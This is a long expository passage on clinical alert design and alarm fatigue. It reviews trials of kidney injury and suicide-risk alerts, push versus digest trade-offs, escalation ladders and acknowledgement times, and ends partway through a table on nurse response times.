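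In a 2015 trial, a program paged the doctor and the pharmacist within an hour of detecting acute kidney injury in a patient. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that the 1,201 patients whose doctors were paged did no better than the 1,192 whose doctors were not, and that the pages hardly changed treatment.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, then tested a pop-up in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. It appeared when a clinician who could place orders opened an affected patient's record, a convenient moment because the clinician was presumably thinking about that patient. It reappeared each time the clinician opened the record until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, which silenced it for that clinician for 48 hours. For patients in the comparison group, the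 software recorded the alert but did not show it.

Among 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those with alerts and 20.9% of those without got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days. Clinicians noticed the pop-ups, and they ordered intravenous fluids a little more often (38.4% with alerts, 34.8% without) and recorded the diagnosis more often (70% with alerts, 63% without).

#### More deaths in two hospitals

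The overall result combined different outcomes at teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, at about 7.9% compared with 9.0% without, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests the harm was real. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.003), and it shrank but did not disappear when Wilson and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were. The death rate at those two hospitals two years before the trial was also 8.6%, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. The researchers also planned the comparison between hospitals before they switched on alerts at either of these two.

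However, they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be divided in many ways. They also could not find a mechanism. The deaths were not explained by extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. They conjecture that the pop-up distracted staff from more important care, that it pushed them to act when no action was needed, or that larger hospitals had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes. They call the finding a source of hypotheses. It is best read as a warning that an informational alert can do harm, not as an estimate of how much.

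Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths. Results seem to depend heavily on the type of study. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies had reported better patient outcomes, whereas the three randomised trials were less favourable. This is a reason to give less weight to before-and-after studies of alerts in general.

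#### Alerts that name something to do

Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it may have nothing obvious to do. The 2021 pop-up linked to a list of tests but made no recommendation for the particular patient. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested narrower alerts, for patients taking a drug that could make the injury worse (MDedge, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, 2022). In a trial of more than 5,000 patients, the alerts led doctors to stop more of these drugs, as intended. One subgroup of patients also did better, though this result should be treated with the same caution as the subgroup results in the earlier trial.

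Push notification also looks more promising where the recipient's whole job is to respond. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Because this was a before-and-after study, other changes at the hospital may account for some of the fall. A benefit is still plausible, since a patient whose breathing is failing can get much worse within the hour and the team could treat at once.

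### Pop-ups against quiet icons

A quieter on-screen signal is a possible compromise between push and pull notification. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared such a signal with a pop-up alert in neurology clinics in Tennessee. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly displayed either a pop-up window or a line in the patient's summary panel reading "elevated suicide risk score". The clinician could open the same window from that line.

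With the pop-up, clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%), compared with 12 of 307 (4%) with the line in the panel. Only 63 of the 121 assessments appeared in the patient's notes, but that is still 22% of visits, far more than the panel line's 4%. In the year before the trial, when there was no display, the notes recorded an assessment for 8% of comparable patients' visits, so the panel line does not seem to have increased assessments.

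This may be partly because people don't see quiet signals. In a small usability study, *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, seven of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice the non-interruptive alert, and the researchers had to point it out. Clinicians also said they put such alerts off and then forgot them. This is the weakness of negotiated interruption outside the laboratory, where work isn't divided into four-and-a-half-minute rounds and nobody counts the unfinished tasks.

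The pop-up had a large effect on clinicians, but that doesn't show that it benefited patients. The model's average risk estimate was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the following month. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded attempts in either group. Hospital records miss some attempts, but a gap this wide suggests that the model overstated the risk for these patients. The pop-up may therefore have been very effective at getting busy clinicians to respond to warnings that were seldom correct.

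Pop-ups can improve decisions when the recommendation is sound and comes as the clinician is deciding. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a pop-up about antibiotics for sinus infections. The share of patients who received the best treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians took a median of seven seconds to deal with the pop-up. The comparison was not randomised, but the parts of the same patients' care that the pop-up did not target barely changed.

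*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear as a doctor prescribes. Interruptive alerts improved prescribing in eight of 12 randomised trials. No randomised trial in the review tested a passive alert, and only three reported what happened to patients.

One of those three shows what can go wrong with the most forceful kind of interruption. The alert was close to a "hard stop", which prevents the doctor from proceeding at all. It was meant to keep doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. But some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. By contrast, *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites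 a hospital that made doctors telephone the laboratory before repeating any of some 1,200 tests. They called about only 3% of blocked orders. Needlessly blocking a duplicate blood test does little harm compared with blocking an urgent antibiotic.

### What a checking interval costs

Instead of interrupting people, a system can let them check for messages themselves, but this adds a delay. If a supervisor opens an inbox every eight hours and messages are equally likely to arrive at any time, a message waits four hours on average and eight at most. For any interval *T*, the average wait is *T*/2 and the longest is *T*. If a problem does its damage within a shorter time *D*, the share of messages read too late is 1 − *D*/*T*. With an eight-hour interval and a two-hour deadline, 75% of messages are read too late.

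This assumes evenly spaced checks. Someone who looks at 9 am, 1 pm and 5 pm also checks three times a day, but two-thirds of messages arrive in the 16 hours overnight and wait eight hours on average. The average wait across all messages is six hours, and the longest is 16.

Interrupting people avoids this delay, but it takes up their time and can lead to errors. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system whose 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds each, but the figure excludes the time people need to pick up what they were doing and the risk that they never do. McFarlane recalls an airline crew in Detroit who broke off their preflight checklist to talk to air traffic control. They did not go back to it, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

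Suppose each interruption takes two minutes, not counting the time to read the message, which is the same however it arrives. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* reports alert rates from a labour ward. The ward's system paged its obstetric staff once every 2.3 hours. In a sample of 34 rooms, the bedside monitors produced a "flashing red" reading about every 31 minutes, and a reading that met a looser set of warning criteria every 9.6 minutes. One person paged at each of these rates would receive about 3.5, 16 or 50 pages in an eight-hour shift.

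| Method | Average delay | Longest delay | Minutes lost per shift at 3.5 alerts | At 16 alerts | At 50 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push each alert | Almost none | Almost none | 7 | 31 | 100 |
| Hourly digest, skipped when empty | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Two-hourly digest, skipped when empty | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Inbox, one check per shift | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |

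At 3.5 alerts a shift, an hourly digest is of little use because it saves about a minute of attention and delays every message by half an hour. At 50 alerts a shift, it saves nearly an hour and a half. Batching is worth considering only when messages are frequent. If they are frequent and the danger also grows within minutes, as it can in childbirth, none of the four methods is acceptable, and the ward has to cut the number of alerts.

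The choice depends heavily on the two-minute figure. If each interruption took five seconds instead, 50 pushed alerts would take up about four minutes a shift, and a digest would rarely be worth the delay. Five seconds may be more accurate for work that people can drop and resume easily, while even two minutes may be too low an estimate for a surgeon or a pilot.

### When to push

The trade-off can be put in one line. Let *p* be the share of messages that report a real problem, *a* the share of those that the recipient can act on straight away, *h* the harm done by each hour of delay, and *c* the cost of an interruption. Compared with an inbox that someone checks every *T* hours, pushing is worthwhile if

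*p* × *a* × *h* × *T*/2 > *c*.

With the same eight-hour inbox and two-minute interruption, if one message in 20 is right and the recipient can always act, pushing is worthwhile when an hour's delay in a real case does more harm than losing ten minutes of the recipient's attention. If only one message in 200 is right, the hour's delay must do more harm than losing 100 minutes. If the recipient can do nothing, *a* is zero and the interruption isn't justified, however urgent the case. For the general kidney injury alerts, *a* may have been close to zero, whereas the drug alerts raised it by naming a drug to stop.

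Nobody can measure *h* exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. An hour's delay matters greatly for a dangerous potassium level and hardly at all for a test result that doctors take nine days to act on. The formula assumes that harm grows steadily. When harm comes suddenly, as when a disk fills up and a service stops, the longest delay matters more than the average.

| Does serious harm develop before the next check? | Can the recipient act now? | Is the message usually right? | How to send it |
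|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Push at once |
| Yes | Yes | No | Confirm it quickly, then push; push unconfirmed only if such messages are few and a miss would be grave |
| Yes | No | Either | Push to someone who can act |
| No | Yes, or by the next check | Yes | Digest or inbox |
| No | Either | No | Keep it in a log for periodic review |

Siriraj's laboratory staff follow the second row when they check a critical value for errors before telephoning. The third row is easy to get wrong because the person who can act may change with every shift, as the intensive care units in Atlanta found. An urgent push also needs an escalation path in case nobody answers.

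The formula understates the harm of pushing in one respect, because it treats every interruption as equally harmful. If false alerts also make people slower to respond to the next real one, each does more harm than the lost minutes alone. Phoning about every abnormal result would soon show whether this happens, because there would be so many calls. A practitioner interviewed for *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020) estimated that it would mean calls for up to 80% of all radiology tests.

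Pull notification also relies on an unstated assumption that there is a maximum time *T* between checks. A message in an inbox waits at most eight hours only if it is somebody's job to check that inbox every eight hours, including on weekends and holidays.

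## Naming a recipient, requiring acknowledgement and escalating

A push notification can arrive on time and still go unanswered because the recipient is in surgery, asleep, or sure that a colleague is dealing with it. The usual way to get an answer is to name one owner and a deputy for the alert, require an acknowledgement by a deadline, and escalate if none arrives. Someone then has to confirm that the owner dealt with the problem. Hospitals can often get an acknowledgement within a minute, but they find it much harder to establish who the owner is and whether that person did anything.

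### One owner and a deputy

When an alert goes to a group, each member has a reason to leave it to the others, because answering takes time and nobody can see whether a colleague has already started. This may be why scans at the Houston veterans' hospital got less follow-up when the hospital alerted two doctors instead of one.

Ownership can be unclear even without a group, since the doctor who orders a test often isn't the one who provides the patient's long-term care. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a 2025 review of research, found that clinicians, other staff and patients disagreed about who should follow up a result. For *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* (2007), Wahls and Cram surveyed 106 primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system. About 7% of their visits were from patients who had asked a specialist clinic for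 test results and been redirected to primary care. Almost half of the clinicians said they generally didn't know the clinical significance of those tests. Making the primary care doctor responsible for every result would therefore leave some results with doctors who don't know enough to act on them. After their 2009 study, Singh and colleagues recommended that every institution decide whether the ordering doctor or the primary care doctor must act, and publicise the decision.

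Unlike a second recipient, a deputy hears nothing until the owner's deadline has passed. The deputy then learns that the owner has not replied, and so has no colleague left to rely on.

Software companies routinely use an on-call rota that names a primary and a secondary engineer for every hour of the week. When monitoring software detects a serious fault, a paging program rings the primary. If the primary doesn't acknowledge the page within a few minutes, the program rings the secondary, and after that usually a manager or the rest of the team. Acknowledging the page shows colleagues who is handling the problem and stops the program from ringing anyone else. An engineer who acknowledges a page and then falls back asleep can therefore do more harm than one who never hears the phone. Some paging programs guard against this by cancelling the acknowledgement after a set time and ringing again,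 unless the engineer has marked the fault as resolved.

It makes sense to treat the sender of an alert as its owner until somebody accepts it. Radiology has moved in this direction. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, a review with practical guidance, McCoubrie (2026) describes how a radiologist's duty used to end with signing the report, whereas radiologists now also have to make sure that urgent reports reach the referring doctor. McCoubrie wants hospitals to provide an alerting system that tracks whether results arrive and makes it easy to redirect one sent to the wrong doctor. However, in a poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress in 2026, 45% had no formal policy for alerting referrers. Without one, radiologists have to chase referrers personally, which discourages busy radiologists from sending alerts at all.

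### Shift changes and absences

A named owner is the right recipient for an alert only while that person is at work. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who complained of painful urination the night before going home. The night doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child in the morning did not know about it. The culture grew bacteria and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with an infection that had spread to the blood, and needed intensive care but recovered.

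Longer absences cause the same problem. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which drew on the veterans' health system's own investigations of delayed diagnoses, found a case in which biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and nobody else received them. In another case, a covering colleague got more than 200 notifications in one day and missed an abnormal result. Naming a deputy may therefore not be enough if they have to handle a full inbox on top of their own.

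In Houston, trainee doctors spent only half a day to a day in the clinic every two weeks. After two weeks, 49% of the alerts about scans ordered by trainees were still unopened, compared with 14% for scans ordered by senior doctors. Someone other than the trainee had responded to 40 of 74 unopened trainee alerts for which the patient's record showed a response. This is reassuring about the doctors, but the hospital was relying on colleagues to notice results that the system had sent to someone who was away.

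The clinicians in Wahls and Cram's survey rated nine possible improvements and gave the highest rating, by a very small margin, to a standard procedure for handing over results when a clinician is absent or leaves. One such procedure is to make a duty slot the owner, so that the alert goes to whoever is on the rota when it arrives. For alerts that are already open, the outgoing person should remain the owner until the incoming person accepts each one, because mentioning "a few results pending" at handover does not transfer ownership of any of them.

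Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020), in *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, describe an Australian emergency department where senior doctors took turns at a daily session for clearing results, using new software that listed every report until someone acknowledged it. A doctor who had not finished dealing with a report could leave it on the list with a note for the next one. Before the change, 70.6% of 1,654 radiology reports on discharged patients showed evidence that a clinician had seen them. Afterwards the figure was 100% of 1,423. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure counted only reports with a written trace in the patient's notes, while a click was enough for the later one. It also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the daily session, which probably mattered because it gave the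 job to a particular person at a particular time.

### Setting a deadline

The deadline for a reply should depend on how quickly the danger grows. If a patient needs treatment within an hour, and treatment takes 15 minutes to start after someone answers the alert, 45 minutes remain to get an answer. If the alert can go to an owner, a deputy and one more person, each gets 15 minutes to reply. The American College of Radiology applies this idea more coarsely, sorting urgent findings by whether a radiologist must communicate them within minutes, hours or days.

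*Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses 53,639 critical laboratory values that a large hospital in Nantong, China, sent to its wards and clinics through its computer system in 2023. The median time to acknowledgement was 35 seconds, but 2,914 alerts (5.43%) had no recorded acknowledgement within the 15-minute deadline, and 536 of those took more than an hour.

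| Department | Critical values | Median time to acknowledgement | None within 15 minutes | More than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 9,364 | 37 seconds | 9.53% | 2.15% |
| Intensive care | 11,074 | 43 seconds | 6.98% | 1.01% |
| Haematology outpatient clinic | 1,237 | 27 seconds | 6.39% | 2.51% |
| Haematology ward | 11,871 | 21 seconds | 2.45% | 0.31% |
| Children's medical ward | 583 | 64 seconds | 1.03% | 0% |
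| Respiratory ward | 665 | 31 seconds | 0.90% | 0% |

The median acknowledgement time is a poor guide to which units have long waits. The children's ward had the slowest median in the hospital but almost no late acknowledgements, while the haematology outpatient clinic had one of the fastest medians and the largest share of waits over an hour. Escalation exists for these rare long waits, so an organisation needs to count them.

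He and colleagues point out that the late acknowledgements clustered in departments with a heavy load. Emergency and intensive care together had 38% of the critical values and 57% of the late acknowledgements. But the number of alerts can't be the whole explanation, because the haematology ward received more than either and was late far less often. Its staff may expect very low blood counts in their patients and so have a routine for them.

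The true share of unanswered alerts may be higher than 5.43%, because the study included only records with an acknowledgement time. This would leave out any alert that nobody acknowledged.

On these figures, a 15-minute deadline would have sent about eight alerts a day to deputies across the whole hospital, and a one-hour deadline between one and two. In about four-fifths of the cases that missed the 15-minute deadline, someone acknowledged the alert within the hour, so many of those eight alerts would have reached a deputy shortly before the owner answered. Eight extra alerts a day still seems a small burden for results this urgent, but they would waste staff time if the results could wait until the next day.

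### Climbing the ladder

Two studies recorded what happened at each step of an escalation ladder. In the first, *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry* (Oliver, Spada and colleagues, 2021), a program screened the records of 3,722 new patients at a mental health service in south London for their risk of developing psychosis. The study examined whether clinicians would respond when the program flagged one of their patients. The research team emailed the responsible clinician, emailed again, and tried a different clinician or the family doctor if the contact details were wrong. If another week passed without an answer, they telephoned.

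| Step | Prompts still unanswered beforehand | Answered at this step |
|---|---|---|
| First email | 115 | 33 |
| Second email | 82 | 20 |
| Third email, to another contact | 62 | 6 |
| Telephone | 56 | 30 |

Clinicians answered 89 of the 115 prompts. They answered 29% after the first email. (The paper reports 37% because it counts only the 89 answered prompts.) The second email got answers from 24% of the remaining clinicians, so one repeat was worth sending. Phone calls got answers from more than half of those who had not answered either email.

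A change in wording may have helped as much as an extra step. At first the emails identified patients only by a number, and clinicians answered 15 of 40. Once the team had permission to use patients' names, clinicians answered 44 of 75. The change came partway through the study, not in a randomised comparison, and the statistical evidence is borderline. The effect is plausible, though, because a clinician who sees only a number has to look up the patient before deciding whether the email matters.

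Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, measured whether clinicians acted on a message, not just whether they replied. The researchers searched the records of about 118,400 patients for possible signs of cancer, such as blood in the stool, that nobody had followed up on in time. For 369 patients with such signs, they sent the primary care clinician a secure email. A week later they checked the patient's record, and if they found no follow-up, they telephoned the clinician or a nurse up to three times. If they could reach neither, they told the clinic's director.

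The emails led to follow-up for 41 of the 369 patients, and the telephone calls led to follow-up for 225 of the remaining 328. The directors heard about 11 patients, and five of them got follow-up. Calling a nurse worked about as well as calling the clinician, which matters if clinicians are already overloaded.

Some of those 225 follow-ups would have happened without the telephone calls. In a randomised comparison group, whose clinicians received no messages, 52.2% of patients had an evaluation by the end of the study, compared with 73.4% of patients whose clinicians received the escalating messages. Escalation as a whole therefore accounts for an extra 21 percentage points, or about 78 of the 369 patients, which is a large benefit for an email and a few phone calls. The study can't show how much of that benefit a telephone call alone would have achieved, because every clinician who got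 a call had already had an email.

Singh and colleagues' 2009 data from Houston also support speaking to someone. When a radiologist talked to a clinician as well as sending the alert, 1.5% of cases lacked timely follow-up, compared with 11.3% with the alert alone. But radiologists generally made those calls only for emergencies, which doctors would have treated faster anyway.

### Three people who each answer 60% of the time

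Suppose a paging program tries three engineers in turn and gives each ten minutes. Each answers within those ten minutes 60% of the time, so each fails to answer 40% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064,

which leaves a 93.6% chance of an answer within half an hour. The chance is 60% after ten minutes and 84% after 20. Three fairly unreliable people make a fairly reliable ladder, and on average the program disturbs only about 1.6 of them per alert.

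The calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose all three engineers use the same phone network, and one alert in 20 goes out while that network is down. During the outage, the chance of an answer is zero. The overall chance falls to 0.95 × 0.936, or about 89%, and adding more engineers on that network cannot raise it above 95%. Putting one step of the ladder on a different channel, such as an app that works over a fixed internet line, would help more than adding any number of engineers.

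One in 20 is far too optimistic for some organisations. A telephone company's most serious alerts are about its own network failing. If its engineers carry phones on that network, the outage that triggers the alert also stops it from reaching them.

A shared cause can be as ordinary as the time of day. Suppose half the alerts arrive by day, when each engineer answers 90% of the time, and half at night, when each answers 30%. Each engineer's average is still 60%, so a log of individual response rates would look the same. The chance that someone on the ladder answers is 99.9% by day, but only 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, at night. The combined figure is 83%, so the share of alerts that go unanswered is nearly three times what the simple calculation predicts. A deputy in another time zone would help, but a second phone for the same engineer probably would not.

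Paging all three engineers at once would give a 93.6% chance of an answer within ten minutes instead of 30, if each still answered 60% of the time. But people who know that two colleagues have the same page may leave it to them. If each person's response rate fell to 40%, the chance would be 78%, and if it fell below about 26%, paging three people would be less likely to get an answer than paging one who answers 60% of the time. Simultaneous paging makes most sense when a ten-minute delay is intolerable, and the first person to accept should then become the owner, with the others able to see this.

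No ladder reaches 100%, so somebody also has to decide in advance what the system does if nobody ever answers.

### Faster acknowledgement without more follow-up

An organisation that introduces deadlines will probably see its acknowledgement times improve, because these are easy to measure and clicking is easy, but it may not deal with more problems. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *Notification of abnormal lab test results in an electronic medical record*, tracked 1,163 alerts about abnormal blood tests. Timely follow-up was missing for 6.4% of the alerts that clinicians had opened and 10.1% of those they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference was real and clinicians had opened every alert, then at the same rates about four of the 79 patients who went without timely follow-up would have received it.

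One reason is that acknowledging an alert can remove the reminder to act on it. In the Houston system, an alert disappeared from the doctor's window once the doctor opened it. A doctor who read an alert between patients and meant to order the scan at lunchtime had to remember to do it unprompted. The faster doctors open their alerts, the more often this is likely to happen.

People under pressure to clear a list can also acknowledge an alert without thinking about it. In the investigations in the veterans' system, one clinician processed several test results at once, missed a positive stool test among them, and never ordered the colonoscopy. Another signed off a note asking for a correction to an order without making the correction. Both responses would count as prompt acknowledgements. The median of 35 seconds in Nantong is enough time to read a number but hardly enough to decide what to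 do about it.

Sometimes the recipient has read the alert carefully but disagrees with it or is unsure what to do. McCoubrie cites studies in which doctors did not follow radiologists' recommendations in 20% to 50% of cases, and notes that they follow definite recommendations more often than conditional ones. Singh and colleagues found in 2010 that the odds of missed follow-up were about seven times higher when the alert pointed to a new diagnosis than when the condition was already known. A patient with a known condition usually already has a plan and perhaps an appointment, whereas somebody has to arrange these for a new diagnosis.

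### Confirming the action

Rules for recording critical results tend to cover only the conversation in which the result is reported. Wongkrajang and colleagues compare three sets of laboratory standards, which require details such as the time of acknowledgement, the name of the person notified and a check that the person heard the result correctly. None of the three requires a record of what that person did next.

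Singh and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an alert should stay on the screen until the doctor signs a statement of the action taken. The statement has to allow for a decision to do nothing yet. At Siriraj, staff responded to 409 of 645 reported potassium values by only monitoring the patient for the first half hour, which may often have been right. A form that offered only treatments would push people towards unnecessary ones. People in a hurry may also pick whatever is at the top of a menu of actions. The work itself can provide evidence that is harder to produce by accident, such as an order for a repeat test, a booked colonoscopy or, in software, a service that has started responding again.

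Meyer and colleagues used this kind of evidence for their first escalation, telephoning when the record showed no follow-up, whether or not the clinician had read the email. After that, they told the directors only about patients whose clinician or nurse they could not reach. Of the 98 patients who never got follow-up, 92 had a clinician or nurse who had taken the call, so the directors were not told about them.

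Speaking to a recipient directly does not guarantee that they will act. In 2009, Singh and colleagues telephoned doctors about the 92 scans without timely follow-up and urged them to act. When the researchers checked the records a week later, the doctors had taken the appropriate action in only half of the cases (46).

Getting organisations to fix this for themselves has also proved difficult. *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial in the US veterans' health system, a design in which every hospital eventually gets the programme but they start in random order. Teams at 11 medical centres received coaching, a menu of possible changes, and software to find abnormal results that might point to bowel or lung cancer and that nobody had followed up. Together, the teams made 47 changes over six months.

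The follow-up rate changed by only −0.8 percentage points for bowel cancer and +0.4 for lung cancer, and the uncertainty around those estimates allows for an improvement of about six points at most. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and a lasting reorganisation may need more than six months. Ten of the 11 teams gave patients better access to their own results, and six tried to reduce notifications. Only two wrote procedures of the kind this section has described, such as steps to ensure that backup clinicians follow up the results they receive. No team chose to give clinicians time to review results and act on them, although this was one of the options.

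## What the hospital evidence shows about alarm fatigue

Escalation works best when unanswered alerts are rare. A nurse on a monitored ward may hear an alarm every few minutes, and most of these alarms need no action. Hospitals have long suspected that staff learn from this to respond late or not at all. Researchers have counted the alarms well, but they have had much more trouble showing that the useless ones slow responses to the others, and they disagree about why that would happen.

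### How many alarms sound, and how few need action

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading passes a limit, when the heart rhythm looks abnormal, or when a sensor comes loose. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 adult intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. That month, 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

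Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all for abnormal heart rhythms, against other signals recorded at the same moment. If a heart had really stopped, for example, the blood pressure should have dropped to almost zero. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Brushing teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a signal that looks like a deadly rhythm. One patient, whose heart gave a weak signal at most of the electrodes, set off 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

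Some kinds of alarm were much more reliable than others. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were right 68% of the time, compared with 3% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow beat.

A correct alarm can still need no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines do not recommend drug treatment in hospital for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Of 3,861 alarms for it, 502 were correct. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, and they came from six patients, five of whom died. Ignoring every one of these alarms would almost always have done no harm, but a nurse who did so would have missed the emergencies.

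Other studies have found that few alarms need action, though their figures vary widely. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers 24 observational studies. It reports that 1% to 26% of alarms needed action in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards and 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. All but one of the studies covered a single hospital each, and only four met the reviewers' standard for a low risk of bias.

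One of those four, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), was a video study at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Reviewers watched the recordings and decided whether each alarm was *valid*, meaning that it described the patient's state correctly. A valid alarm was also *actionable* if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. On the ordinary ward, 87% of the 266 heart rate alarms were valid, but none was actionable.

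Recent studies have counted far more alarms but usually judged them less closely. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies in Kenya. Because 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, they inferred that many needed no action. Some of the alarms were due to the monitors' settings, which triggered an alarm when blood oxygen went above 96%. In total, 44.5% of readings were above that limit. Staff were supposed to switch it off for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but did not always do so.

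*From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, describes a system that sent an alert once a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes. It produced only 4.5 alerts per patient per day, but 878 of its 972 alerts concerned technical problems, and reviewers judged only 33 of the other 94 correct.

| Study | Setting | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | Adult intensive care | Correct ventricular tachycardia alarm lasting at least 30 seconds, with no implanted device to end it | 0.3% of 3,861 |
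| Bonafide and colleagues | Children's intensive care | Valid alarm that led, or should have led, to treatment or consultation | 12.9% of 1,014 |
| Bonafide and colleagues | Children's ward | The same | 1.0% of 1,431 |
| Masabo and colleagues | Newborn unit | Alarm lasting more than 30 seconds | 13% of 565,413 |
| *From perception to response* | Wearable monitors | Correct alert about the patient's condition | 35% of 94 |

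The last row measures only correctness, so it is not comparable with the 1% on the children's ward. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an action. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) used a database of almost 13.5 million alarms to write rules for sorting alarms automatically (*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*). Under their rules, an alarm is actionable if staff changed the patient's breathing support or medication soon afterwards. Examining the patient does not count, so if a nurse comes to the bedside and decides to wait and watch, the alarm is classed as nonactionable, although it may have been useful. Such counts probably understate the value of alarms, but in most of these settings the useful share could double and still be a minority.

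### Filming nurses' responses

Bonafide and colleagues studied whether nurses who had just heard many nonactionable alarms responded more slowly to the next one. They put up to six cameras in a patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours between August 2012 and July 2013. The 40 sessions were split evenly between intensive care and the ward. When possible, they chose patients with unusually many alarms.

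The researchers measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. They analyzed 647 alarms of types that could signal a threat to life, all of which sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each, they counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms analysed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
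|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, responses generally slowed. On the ward, nurses answered most alarms about as quickly as before (the median hardly changed), but the slowest tenth of responses came after more than an hour instead of after 25 minutes.

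The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, and those differences could explain the result. A patient with 80 alarms in two hours may be sicker, and a nurse with a sicker patient may be busier. The nurse may also have learned from earlier visits that morning that the child kicks off the sensor. On the ward, the monitors also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses deciding whether to hurry had to rely largely on what they already knew about the patient. The nurses also knew that the researchers were filming them, and four of the 36 said that this made them respond faster.

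Bonafide's team then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit between July 2014 and November 2015. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports the results. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. With more data, the researchers could adjust for several influences at once, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time, though other factors did.

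| Nurses responded faster when | Median response | Median response otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
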